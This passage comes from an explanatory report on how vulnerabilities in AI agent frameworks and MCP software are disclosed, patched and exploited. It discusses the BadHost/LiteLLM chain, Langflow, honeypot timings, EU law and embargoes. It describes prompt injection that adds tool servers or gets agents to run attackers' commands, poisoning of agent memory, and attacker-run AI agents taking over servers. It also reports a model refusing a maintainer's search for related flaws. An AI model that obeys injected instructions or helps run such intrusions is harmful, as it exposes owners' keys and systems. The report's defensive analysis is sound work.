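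Coding assistants fall between these cases, because the file belongs to the user but a stranger's web page may influence the edit. Cursor published an advisory for a flaw that let a prompt injection add a tool server without approval, and fixed it by blocking such edits, according to Cantina. It rejected OX Security's report because the user had to accept the edit. OX objects that users may approve a change without knowing what it contains. Approval is a reasonable boundary only if the assistant shows the full command.

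Anthropic is therefore right about where the flaw is, but the library could make it rarer, as OX argues. Leaving the work to applications can leave users exposed for longer. OX reported the Langflow flaw on 11 January 2026, for example, and did not receive a direct acknowledgement until 18 March. A compulsory flag would break existing applications when they upgraded the library, but the library's maintainers could begin with a warning and require the flag in a later version.

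### What changed in MCP

flyingpenguin reports that after OX's first report, Anthropic added a warning to its SECURITY.md that STDIO adapters "should be used with caution". The July 2026 revision of MCP did not adopt OX's proposals for how applications launch servers. In Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the application still starts the server as a local program, with no limit on which program it may choose.

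The official guidance is stricter about consent. By August 2026 it required any application with one-click installation of local servers to show the full, exact command, warn that it could be dangerous and wait for approval. For a separate proxy service that starts tool servers, it only recommended a sandbox and extra authorization for dangerous commands. The guidance is therefore weaker for the proxy service, even though that setup is closer to the web applications in OX's report and more likely to involve a stranger.

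Model Context Protocol's security policy states that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox". It excludes reports of flaws that only let the application or the tool server crash or stall the other. When the project accepts a report, the maintainers of one library check whether the others are affected so that they can release fixes together, but OX's report never reached that stage.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July revision moved security work from the protocol to developers. That is the opposite of what OX wanted, though Kale builds agent systems that use MCP, and most of the revision concerned remote connections. Developers already seem to be struggling with that work. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws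 in software built on MCP, and that many were still unpatched in late November. Those findings cover MCP software in general, so they are only indirect evidence about STDIO.

### The 13 rejected reports

OX calls its list of rejected reports partial and divides it by type of project:

| Type | Number | Projects and companies |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol and transport code | 6 | Anthropic's MCP, LangChain's MCP adapters, FastMCP, browser-use, an AWS project for running MCP servers, NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit |
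| Coding assistants | 4 | Gemini CLI, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor |
| Applications | 3 | OpenHands, PromptFoo, Firebase Studio |

OX gives three reasons for the rejections but does not say which reason applies to which project. Some maintainers said that letting users run code was the purpose of the system. This is a good answer if the user owns the machine or has permission to run code there, but a poor one if strangers can register.

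Others, including LangChain, replied that their code was only a transport layer, so developers who used it were responsible for securing their own applications. This fairly describes an adapter that passes commands on, but it leaves users unprotected if the application's developer assumes that the adapter handles security.

The remaining reason for rejection was that the code ran in a sandbox, but this doesn't address OX's worry about stolen computing time. A company that offers free code execution accepts some of that risk and can limit it with quotas. Without details of each sandbox, these rejections should not count as 13 confirmed vulnerabilities or as evidence that all 13 products are safe.

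### How severe was BadHost?

Starlette's maintainers accepted that BadHost needed a fix, so the dispute was over its severity. Their advisory scored the flaw 6.5, or "medium", based on its effect inside the library, which gets part of an address wrong. A page that OSTIF links to says the finders considered it critical, but X41's own score was 7, or "high". "Critical" therefore describes the damage to some downstream applications better than either score.

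The CVSS formula shows how much depends on the application. Each row below assumes the same easy attack, with an exploitability of 3.887, and changes only the harm:

| What the bypassed check protects | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the application uses the rebuilt address only for links | None, none, none | 0 |
| A list of installed models | Low, none, none | 5.3 |
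| The case assumed in Starlette's advisory | Low, low, none | 6.5 |
| vLLM's main functions, as scored in its own advisory | High, none, high | 9.1 |
| A tool that runs code | High, high, high | 9.8 |

For the last row, the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.873, and adding 3.887 gives 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8. A library's maintainers can't calculate this score for applications they have never seen, some of which are private.

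FIRST, which also publishes the CVSS standard, tells scorers in its guide to version 3.1 to assume a reasonable worst case for a flaw in a library, and to recalculate the score for each product that uses the library. By that rule, 6.5 was too low. X41 had found popular projects that used the rebuilt address in security checks, and attacks on such projects led to a login bypass and even RCE, according to the page OSTIF links to. But a score of 9.8 for everyone would have alarmed many companies whose applications had no such check. The most useful scores come from downstream projects that publish their own, as vLLM did.

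OSTIF calls BadHost a "responsibility gap" because Starlette's maintainer had no obligation to downstream projects but could save each of them from having to make its own fix. OX makes much the same argument about MCP, but restricting MCP commands could stop legitimate tool servers from starting. Starlette's fix had almost no effect on legitimate users because it rejected headers that the web standard forbids.

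### Assigning a CVE after a refusal

The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability broadly, as either a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Implicit policies matter because few projects write down that website visitors may not run programs on the server. A visitor who does so through a public form clearly violates such a policy, but a programmer who edits a file on a laptop does not violate any.

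The CNA whose scope fits the product most closely gets the first chance to assign a number. For a large company's product, that CNA is often the company itself. If it refuses or does not respond, another CNA whose scope covers the product may assign one, and MITRE acts as a CNA of last resort. The maintainer can object, and the record may then carry a "disputed" tag. Either side can appeal to the organisations that oversee the CNA.

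Even so, as in the openagents case, another CNA has to be persuaded that that particular product has a vulnerability. The identifiers in OX's advisory are for applications and developer tools, and none is for Anthropic's library. This fits the CVE definition fairly well, because the library alone has no visitors and no policy about what they may do.

A maintainer can also fix a flaw without announcing it. Pillar Security complained that this happened with OpenCode, an open-source coding assistant (Poireault, 2026, *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*). The flaw could let a malicious MCP server run code on Windows when a developer began to sign in (The Hacker News, 2026, *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows*). Until someone publishes an advisory, a dependency scanner has no affected versions to look for, and users have little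 reason to update quickly.

### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, assigns duties by role. A manufacturer supplies a product under its own name as part of a commercial activity, even if the product is free. An open-source steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The Act generally does not cover people who publish software without making money from it or who contribute code to someone else's project.

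| | Manufacturer | Open-source steward | Unpaid developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 11 September 2026 | Must report exploited flaws and severe security incidents | No duty yet, on a literal reading | None |
| From 11 December 2027 | Must also meet requirements for secure design, safe defaults and updates | Must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and make some reports | None |
| Largest fine for breaking the main duties | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None | None |

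Article 14 of the Act, which covers manufacturers' reports, took effect in September 2026. Article 24 extends part of Article 14 to stewards, but only to the extent that they help develop the software or run systems for its development. Article 24 takes effect with most of the Act in December 2027, so the wording implies that stewards' reporting duties start then.

A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning, through a single platform, to the responsible national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of learning of the flaw, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These duties cover products already on the market. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

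A manufacturer must report a flaw once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration is not enough, but the flaw does not need a CVE identifier or a high severity score. If attackers used the settings page of a commercial agent product to run commands, the product's manufacturer would have to report the flaw even if Anthropic still considered the library's behaviour normal.

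The duties that begin in 2027 are more relevant to who must fix a shared flaw. Manufacturers will have to take care when choosing components, including free ones. If they find a flaw in a component, they must report it to the maintainer, repair their own product and share any fix they have written. A company that found BadHost in its product could not simply wait for Starlette's volunteers to fix it. The volunteers would probably have no duties, because accepting donations without seeking a profit does not count as a commercial activity.

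The position of the MCP libraries is less clear because they are free, but several of their maintainers work for companies that sell products built on them. Whether or not the libraries change, those companies will have to give the downloadable products they sell in the EU secure default settings.

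## Do fixes hold, and do they reach users before attackers?

Once somebody has accepted responsibility for a flaw, users remain at risk until a maintainer releases a fix, the fix removes the cause, and users install it. If attackers got into a machine in the meantime, its owner also has to repair the damage. Agent projects do well at releasing fixes, but the evidence about the other three steps is thinner and mostly discouraging.

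### Most advisories name a fixed version

Of the 261 advisories that Costa checked for the most-reported AI packages, 250 named a fixed version. Six of the other 11 came with a code change or a notice from the maintainers, and five had neither, including one for a remote code execution flaw in Langflow, CVE-2026-0770. All 53 advisories for Django, aiohttp and Wagtail, three established web projects, named a fixed version, so the AI packages were only slightly behind.

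Costa checked what the records contained but did not test whether the fixes worked. In Shen and colleagues' sample, 27% of attempted fixes left the flaw exploitable. A project can therefore release a new version in response to nearly every report and still have many of the same flaws.

### Langflow closed one route at a time

Each block in a Langflow workflow is Python that users can edit, so the server has to run code they write. The maintainers can't remove that ability without removing much of the product.

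CVE-2025-3248 was in a Langflow function that checked whether the code for a block was valid. Python runs some parts of a function while reading its definition, so checking submitted code also ran some of it, and Langflow did not require a login. Version 1.3.0 added that requirement, but anyone with an account could still run code on the server, and on many installations the login did not keep strangers out. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog in May 2025.

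Ten months later the same thing happened in another function. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) explains that this function deliberately required no login, because it ran workflows that their owners had made public. But it also accepted a replacement workflow from the visitor and ran the Python in its blocks without a sandbox. Requiring a login would have broken public workflows, so version 1.9.0 instead made the function use the workflow saved on the server and ignore the visitor's version. This is a better repair than the first, because a visitor to a public workflow no longer chooses the code.

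ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes CVE-2026-9198, which let strangers run code by combining several of Langflow's functions. The flaw affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, so companies that had installed 1.9.0 were still vulnerable, and attackers were already using it by August. ThreatCluster's *CISA Adds Seven Exploited Vulnerabilities; IBM Warns of Langflow OSS Flaws* (2026) reports that in September IBM, which owns the company behind Langflow, warned of two more critical flaws that allowed code execution or command injection.

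The first two patches each closed one route to the part of Langflow that runs code, but neither isolated that part from the server's files and keys. As long as that part can access them, every route the developers overlook is another critical flaw.

SGLang's repair of ShadowMQ was still incomplete in November 2025. SGLang loaded pickles in more than one part of its code, so patching one part would not fix the others. Upgrading to a newer version may therefore not remove the flaw, and a company that runs SGLang should check that every socket that can receive a pickle authenticates the sender. Until it has confirmed this, it should keep those sockets off any network that strangers can reach.

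A release that completely fixes one flaw may still contain others, as happened with LiteLLM. In CVE-2026-42208, the gateway inserted a caller's key into the text of a database query, so a stranger could add instructions to the query. Version 1.83.7 passes the key separately, so the database no longer treats it as an instruction. But that version still contained CVE-2026-59822. If a caller's token failed one kind of check, LiteLLM continued with an empty user record that had no restrictions, so anyone with a made-up token could use the gateway's MCP connections. Forkast reports that users needed version 1.84.0 to fix that flaw.

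### Who has installed the new version?

Many projects depend on Starlette, but no published figure shows what share of its users have moved to version 1.0.1. OSTIF complained of "slow uptake" on 26 May, only five days after the release, but few companies update a web library that quickly. Anyscale told its customers that vulnerable versions "remain widely deployed", but it inferred this from how recent the fix was.

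Researchers could track whether fixes reach users by testing the same set of servers every week, with their owners' permission, and recording how many still mishandle a malformed Host header. This would be a better measure than download counts for each version, which automated builds inflate.

Delay is likely for several reasons, the first being that users have to hear about the fix. Many learn of one from Dependabot, a GitHub service that compares a project's packages with GitHub's global advisory database. LiteLLM's maintainers published their advisory for the database flaw in their own repository on 20 April 2026, but it did not reach the global advisory database until 24 April. The OSV record for BadHost dates GitHub's review to 4 June, 14 days after the fixed version came out.

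The severity rating may have caused more delay, because many companies set their patching deadlines by it. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) blamed BadHost's poor patch rates on its "medium" score. That is plausible, but the commenter had no figures either.

Users who know about a fix may not receive it automatically. Developers often pin a package, which means telling the installer to use one exact version:

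```
starlette==0.46.1    # stays on this version until someone edits the line
starlette>=1.0.1     # accepts the repaired version or a later one
```

Pinning a dependency is sensible because it stops an unexpected update from breaking an application. It would also have protected a company from the malicious Ultralytics releases if the company had pinned an earlier version. But pinning also blocks updates that fix known flaws. Sometimes the framework sets the restriction. For example, if an agent framework accepts only versions of Starlette below 1.0, its users cannot easily install 1.0.1 until the framework's maintainers change that limit.

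After changing the pinned version, someone also has to rebuild and redeploy an application that runs in a container. Outside a container, a running Python program generally keeps using the old code in memory until someone restarts it.

Linux distributions make it harder to tell from a version number whether a system is patched. The Starlette project fixed BadHost only in the 1.x series, so anyone on an older series needed a major upgrade to get the fix. Debian's maintainers instead backported the fix, copying it into their older packages. Debian's security tracker lists a package based on Starlette 0.26.1 as fixed in one Debian release and one based on 0.46.1 as fixed in the next. A scanner that looks only for 1.0.1 will wrongly report both as vulnerable. In a still older release, Debian decided not to fix the flaw and recorded it as a "minor issue". That may be reasonable for most programs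 in that release, but it is dangerous for anyone who runs an agent server there with a login check based on the rebuilt address.

### How soon do attackers arrive?

Much of the evidence about timing comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers that look like real installations but hold nothing of value. Almost anyone who contacts one is therefore scanning, testing or attacking. Sysdig runs honeypots on several cloud services, and its reports from the first half of 2026 give times to the minute. In such reports, "within hours" can refer to a scan to check whether a flaw is present, an attempt to exploit it, or a compromise that gives the attacker control or data.

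| Software and flaw | Advisory (UTC) | First event on a decoy (UTC) | Delay | What the visitor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI, CVE-2026-44338 | 11 May, 13:56 | 11 May, 17:40 | 3 hours 44 minutes | Scan: requested the list of agents without logging in |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March, 20:05 | 18 March, 16:04 | 19 hours 59 minutes | Attempt: sent a harmless command to test the flaw |
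| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March, 20:05 | 18 March, 20:55 | 24 hours 50 minutes | Compromise: took the decoy's stored settings, where keys are usually kept |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | 24 April, 16:17 | 26 April, 04:24 | 36 hours 7 minutes | Attempt: tried to read keys from the database |

The PraisonAI event was the fastest and the least harmful. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, describes a scanner that made two passes, each with about 70 requests and lasting under a minute. One request matched the flaw in the advisory and confirmed that the login was off, but the scanner never started the agents' workflow. The scanner also tried many addresses used by other agent and MCP software. The advisory may not have prompted the visit, since a general scanner for AI servers might have requested `/agents` anyway, but this one did look for PraisonAI by name.

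Some PraisonAI users could not have patched before the scanner arrived. Clark notes that at the time of publication, the newest release on the Python Package Index was still 4.6.33, which is vulnerable. The fix came in 4.6.34.

The Langflow attackers went much further and stole data. Sysdig had found no public demonstration code when the first attack came, and concluded that the advisory gave enough detail for an attack, since it named the vulnerable function and explained how code reached it. Sysdig recorded six source addresses in 48 hours. Four sent the same test and probably belonged to one operator. The other two sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) distinguishes the first attempt from the first theft, which came almost five hours later.

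Sysdig set up its Langflow decoys only after the advisory appeared, so it could not have seen any attack before then. Attackers therefore waited at most twenty hours after the advisory.

For LiteLLM, the delay depends on which disclosure it is measured from. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, counts from the global database entry, because that is when most defenders' tools would have detected the flaw. Counting from the maintainers' advisory gives five days and seven hours. The attacker went directly to the three tables that hold LiteLLM's keys and settings and corrected the spelling of one table's name, which suggests some knowledge of the source code. Clark saw nobody use a stolen key afterwards and does not call the event a compromise.

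NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* gives 8 May as its publication date, 12 days after the attempt. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog that same day and gave federal agencies until 11 May to act. A company that waited for either listing before acting would have been too late to block this attempt.

According to Sysdig, organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch. This figure is for software in general, and nobody has measured it for agent frameworks. If it is even roughly right for them, attackers will reach most internet-facing servers before their owners have updated. An owner of such a server who cannot update on the first day does better to block the vulnerable function or take the server off the internet.

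### What 90 days of decoys showed

The security company Wiz ran decoys for longer and imitated a wider range of software. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers its decoys for LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow and several databases and model servers. Many of the attackers clearly knew the software they were attacking. On LiteLLM, they read the gateway's master key from the running program's memory because it was not in any file. On Langflow, one attacker hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder, where an administrator might overlook it.

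Other attackers used LiteLLM's preview functions to run a program that installed a cryptocurrency miner and then responded like a real tool server, so the connection test appeared to succeed.

Some attackers needed no flaw in the code. They sent prompts that tried to make an agent run a command contacting an address they controlled. If the contact came through, they knew that the agent followed strangers' instructions and could run commands. Wiz did not capture the prompts, so it reconstructed their likely wording from the commands that ran. Updating the framework would not stop this attack, but requiring a login or removing the agent's command tool would.

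Decoys are good evidence of what attackers look for and how they behave once inside, but they can't show how many real companies attackers have broken into. Wiz gives no totals for attacks or attackers, and such totals can mislead. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that decoys run by another company, Zenity Labs, received hundreds of attempts on LiteLLM on the day its developers patched a code-execution flaw. Those attempts could have come from a handful of people, since the scanner that visited Sysdig's PraisonAI decoy sent about 140 requests by itself.

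A decoy is also open to the internet by design, whereas many real installations sit behind a proxy or on a private network. Intruders already inside a company's network will never touch a decoy elsewhere, and a careful attacker may recognise one and leave. Security firms also choose which programs to imitate, so a framework that none of them imitates may look safe only because no decoy is recording attacks on it.

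### Two flaws that were worse together

An attacker needed a valid key to exploit LiteLLM's preview functions, and NVD's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail* rates that flaw 8.7, or "high". BadHost, a flaw in Starlette, could let an attacker bypass a login check but not run code on its own, and its advisory rated it 6.5. LiteLLM is built on Starlette, so some installations had both flaws.

*CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026), by the security company Horizon3.ai, confirmed that someone with no account could combine the two vulnerabilities to run code on the gateway's machine. BadHost got the request past the key check, and the preview function then started the program. Horizon3.ai scored the combination 10.

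Neither advisory could have given that score, because each covered one package. The authorities also took a while to treat both flaws as urgent:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | The LiteLLM flaw becomes public |
| 21 May | Starlette 1.0.1 fixes BadHost |
| 27 May | CISA's first assessment of BadHost records no exploitation and only partial impact |
| 1 June | Horizon3.ai confirms that the two flaws work together |
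| 8 June | CISA adds the LiteLLM flaw to the KEV catalog, with a deadline of 22 June for federal agencies |
| 26 August | Microsoft describes a real break-in that fits the combination |
| 2 September | CISA adds BadHost to the catalog, with a deadline of 16 September |

CISA's assessment of 27 May is in the CVE record for BadHost, and the September dates come from Penligent, a security company. An organisation that waited for the KEV listing before updating Starlette would have remained vulnerable to BadHost for 104 days after the fix. On 2 September CISA also listed CVE-2026-59822, the LiteLLM flaw that remained in version 1.83.7.

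Horizon3.ai tells users to update both LiteLLM and Starlette. LiteLLM 1.83.7 came out before Starlette 1.0.1, the repaired version, so installing that LiteLLM release could not have brought in the fix. A company that updated only LiteLLM may still have had a key check that outsiders could confuse.

Microsoft (2026) provides the best evidence of harm, because its investigators examined real installations. In one, attackers ran commands through a company's LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft has high confidence that they got in through the gateway's exposed interface. It says the evidence is consistent with an attack that combined the two flaws, though this doesn't quite prove that the attackers used them. The attackers copied the gateway's keys and database password, used the password to read more keys from the database, and installed a miner. They also added their own login key to a service account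 so they could return.

Wiz says other researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to the same combination. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271 (GCVE-0-2026-42271)* shows that CISA's entry for the LiteLLM flaw lists ransomware use as "unknown". CISA records only campaigns it has confirmed, so this does not contradict the researchers, but the evidence linking Qilin is still weaker than Microsoft's evidence of theft and mining.

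### What an update cannot repair

Cohen fixed Ruflo within hours of Noma's report, but the fix could affect only later requests. If an attacker had already copied the owner's keys, those keys would keep working until the owner cancelled them with each provider. The attacker could use them from another machine without contacting Ruflo again.

Ruflo's agents also keep a memory of notes that they read during later tasks. An attacker who had reached the exposed bridge could have added false facts or instructions to it. The repaired program would still load those notes, and the model could not reliably distinguish them from its own. This may never have happened, but the owner of an exposed installation could not rule it out by checking the version number. The safest fix is to restore the memory from a backup that predates the exposure. Without such a backup, the owner would have to review the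 notes or delete them.

Microsoft's second case shows why an attacker's code has to be removed before stolen keys are replaced. Attackers broke into RAGFlow, a program that lets a model search a company's documents, and altered its startup code. RAGFlow then sent them a copy of every model-provider key entered in its settings. If an owner had noticed the theft and immediately entered new keys, the attackers would have received those too. Restarting RAGFlow would not have helped, because the altered code loaded again each time.

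The owner of such a server should disconnect it, save the logs and cancel the old keys at once. They should add new keys only after rebuilding the server from a clean copy with the repaired version. Rebuilding also removes login keys and scheduled tasks that attackers left, unless someone copies the old files back. If a vulnerable copy of LiteLLM was reachable from the internet, Clark advises treating the whole database as stolen, even without evidence of theft, and checking the model providers' bills for requests from unfamiliar addresses.

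Companies can limit the disruption by preparing in advance. Microsoft recommends giving each team its own key with a spending limit, and keeping the providers' keys in a dedicated store rather than in the gateway's settings. A stolen key then costs the company less, and the company can cancel it without interrupting other teams' work.

### Repairs that remove a class of flaw

Some repairs prevent mistakes that nobody has found yet. Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats that hold only data, so later changes to the same code can bring the danger back only by reintroducing pickle. LiteLLM's repair of its database query works similarly, because the database receives the caller's key as data. A project gets the full benefit only when it makes the change everywhere. LiteLLM's developers could search their code for other queries assembled from text, and SGLang's could search for every socket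 that loads a pickle.

Authentication by default protects users who never read the documentation. Wiz lists Flowise, Langflow and Ollama among the tools that ship without it. PraisonAI's newer server supports an authentication key and accepts connections only from its own machine unless the operator changes the setting. But Clark found that the project's sample configuration still opened the older server to every network address with the login off, without warning the operator. Existing installations often keep their old settings through an update, so a new default mostly helps new users. Requiring a key at start-up would protect existing users too. The authentication check also has to refuse access when something goes wrong, and LiteLLM's check failed to do so in CVE-2026-59822.

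Isolation is the most valuable repair for software that is meant to run users' code. Langflow can't stop running Python, but it could run each workflow in a sandbox that holds only the keys the workflow needs. An attacker who found another unguarded function would then gain much less from it.

A container alone does not always provide that isolation. In Microsoft's third case, attackers got into Kestra, a program that automates sequences of tasks, and ran their own commands as a workflow. Kestra was in a container, but the container had access to the control socket of Docker, the program that manages all the containers on the machine. The attackers used the socket to read the settings of the other containers, where many companies keep passwords. Operators often connect that socket so that workflows can start their own containers. If the workflows ran on a separate machine with nothing else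 on it, they could still start containers without exposing the others.

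## What changes when AI systems find and exploit the flaws?

An embargo protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw before the maintainers fix it. That used to be a fairly safe assumption. By one 2017 estimate, outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year. AI agents can now find flaws, report them and build working attacks with little human help, so some maintainers doubt that secrecy still gives them more time to fix flaws.

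Lbath, Suri and colleagues at NIST, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland compared such worries with public records in *SoK* (2026). They used 304,028 CVE records published since 2018, the KEV catalog, Chrome's bug tracker and a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors.

### More than twice as many flaws, but no faster

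| Measure | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 in 2025 | 89,749 |
| Records that name an AI system as the finder | 268 in 2025 | 2,290 by the end of October |
| Share of flaws rated High or Critical | 46% in 2025 | 56% from July to October |
| Median time from report to fix (Zero Day Initiative) | 96 to 119 days in every year since 2016 | Within the same range |
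| Median time from CVE record to KEV listing | 2 to 5 days in every year since 2022 | Within the same range |
| Median time from CVE record to public exploit code | 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025 | 5 days |

The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled, but the time taken to fix or attack them did not change noticeably. It is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI, because few records mention the tool that found the flaw. Records crediting an AI system made up less than 3% of the total in each quarter, which is certainly an undercount. Severe bugs at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, which is a better clue to AI's role because people had missed these bugs for so long. Agent frameworks are too young to contain such bugs, but some of the software they depend on is old enough.

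The repair times are less reassuring than they look, because the median covers only flaws that vendors fixed and leaves out any report that a volunteer never opened. The Zero Day Initiative also sets a deadline of 120 days, which companies with paid staff can plan around. In the latest quarter the median rose to 148 days, though with only 28 cases this could be chance.

### Why attacks within hours do not change the average

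Sysdig's decoys recorded visitors within hours of an advisory. This is consistent with a stable median, because some attackers were already that quick. Every year since 2022, CISA has listed 24% to 30% of the exploited flaws in the sample on or before the day their CVE records appeared.

The KEV date also doesn't reliably show when attacks began. The LiteLLM database flaw entered the NVD and the KEV catalog on the same day, although Sysdig had seen an attempt to exploit it 12 days earlier. A late CVE identifier can delay both dates equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

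Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, measures the time from a patch's release to the first attack it observes. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, and to about minus seven in 2025, meaning attacks typically began before the patch. Most of this drop happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

Demonstrations of AI systems exploiting flaws go well beyond what appears in records of real attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public at the time of each. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations, which they cannot distinguish with their data. Defenders may have absorbed more findings without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using these systems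 enough for it to show in the catalogues. If attackers exploit the same share of a larger number of flaws, even at the same speed, companies will have more urgent updates to install.

### The cohttp case

The best-known argument against embargoes came from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor and OCaml maintainer. In August 2026 Madhavapeddy fixed a flaw in cohttp, a library for handling web requests in the OCaml programming language. Although cohttp is not an agent framework, it does a similar job to the web libraries beneath them, and its flaw, a path traversal, is common in agent tools. The library removed the parts of a path that lead out of a folder, but it did this before decoding the path, so encoded ones got through.

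| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | The OCaml security team receives Sapphire Livingstone's report |
| 14 August | Madhavapeddy proposes a fix in public, and probes reach Madhavapeddy's website about ten minutes later |
| 20 August | Version 6.3.0 comes out with the fix |
| 22 August | Madhavapeddy publishes an account of the case |
| 29 August | The CVE record appears |

OCaml's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026) gives the dates of the report, the public fix and the release, and OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) gives the date of the CVE record. According to Madhavapeddy's *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), the report came from work with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. Before studying the patch, Madhavapeddy asked Fable to look for related problems, but it refused on security grounds. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has no such restriction, found several. Madhavapeddy's agent then built a working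 attack on a local server in under a minute.

Madhavapeddy concludes from this that even a rumour of a flaw is now dangerous, because an agent needs only a rough idea of where to look. The post cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when given their CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them.

The evidence for automated watchers is weaker. Scanners constantly try path traversals on public websites, and the post does not record how often similar probes arrived before 14 August. The ten-minute gap is suspicious, but it comes from one website on one day. The experiment with the agent is more convincing, although the person directing it already knew what kind of flaw to ask for. A fairer test would give an agent true and false rumours about many libraries and count how often it found a real flaw.

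The flaw was exposed once the proposed fix was public, and users then waited six days for a release, so this is also not quite a case of a failed embargo. The AG-UI client had the same problem for longer, with fixes for three flaws public but not included in any release.

### Shorter embargoes and other replies

The simplest remedy is to review the fix in private, then publish the code and the release together. The release notice, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, credits only four reviewers, including Madhavapeddy, so they could have worked in a private copy of the code, though a wider group might have caught mistakes they missed.

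A quick release doesn't protect people who don't install it. Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed every packaged version of cohttp as vulnerable after the fix was released. Chrome can update itself, but a library's maintainers have no control over the machines that run it. Even silent automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines in one study cited by Lbath and colleagues, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

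Projects can also protect users before explaining the patch. Athena's plan to distribute hardened versions early is one example. Operators could also turn on logins, isolate the agent's tools or put a strict proxy in front of the server. These steps are good practice anyway, so they reveal little about the flaw. An urgent instruction to disable one named function would give an attacker a much better clue. Nobody has yet found a general way to distribute open-source fixes before their code is public.

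Linux maintainers, by contrast, now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public, presumably because others can find it with the same model. This makes sense if a cheap search finds the bug, but less if the finder spent heavily or used a restricted model. Secrecy also adds work when there are many reports to handle. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list discussion, Stanley (2026), a coordinator for large projects that limit embargoes to 90 days, writes that their processes are "bursting at the seams".

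A simple calculation helps to show what a shorter embargo is worth. If other people rediscover flaws at a steady yearly rate, then:

Chance of rediscovery = 1 − (1 − yearly rate)^(days ÷ 365)

| Length of embargo | Old estimate of 5.7% a year | Invented rate of 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.4% | 16% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 7 days | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Nobody has measured the new rate of rediscovery. Even if it were 50%, a week-long embargo would carry about the same risk of rediscovery as a 90-day one used to, but finishing the repair in a week is hard.

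Flaws in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and Drupal, show how far that is from current practice. Wiz found the first one on 19 August 2026 with the help of Google and OpenAI models, and had a working attack on Drupal the next day. According to Wiz's timeline, reproduced in Willison (2026), Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August, the PHP project acknowledged the reports four weeks later, and the fix was due on 21 October. In what appears to be the same case, three parties reported one PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it while the fix was still under embargo. That timing makes the case stronger evidence against long embargoes than cohttp.

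### Eleven minutes to a flaw in MONAI Label

Most evidence about AI-run attacks comes from the traces they leave on victims' machines or decoys. But in September 2026 Amazon found an attacker's own server, open to the internet without a login, that held the full history of prompts and results. The attacker was using Cairn, an open-source agent framework for testing defences, and had left it exposed, like the servers in Wiz's and Sysdig's studies.

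*Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes records of a campaign in which an attacker gave AI agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands. The campaign lasted about 48 hours, and most of it failed. The agents spent 16 hours on one database without success, and on another server they tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords.

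A third server ran MONAI Label, which helps people label medical images with AI and is not an agent framework. The agents mapped the program and found an upload function with a field vulnerable to path traversal. They were writing files to the server about 11 minutes after they started mapping the program, and they eventually gained full control. The flaw was previously unknown, so there was no patch to install.

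Amazon attributes the campaign, with moderate confidence, to an actor linked to China, based on the language of the prompts, the time zone and the choice of targets. The records are clearer about what the agents did than about who ran them. A person still chose the goal and the targets, and the 11-minute figure excludes time spent on failed attempts. But failed attempts take an attacker little effort when agents do the work, and Ananto and colleagues found 64 path traversals in MCP servers, so similar agents would probably find ways into agent software too.

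CISA added the MONAI Label flaw to the KEV catalog on 23 November, 76 days after the campaign began, and gave federal agencies three days to patch it.

### Reading all the reports

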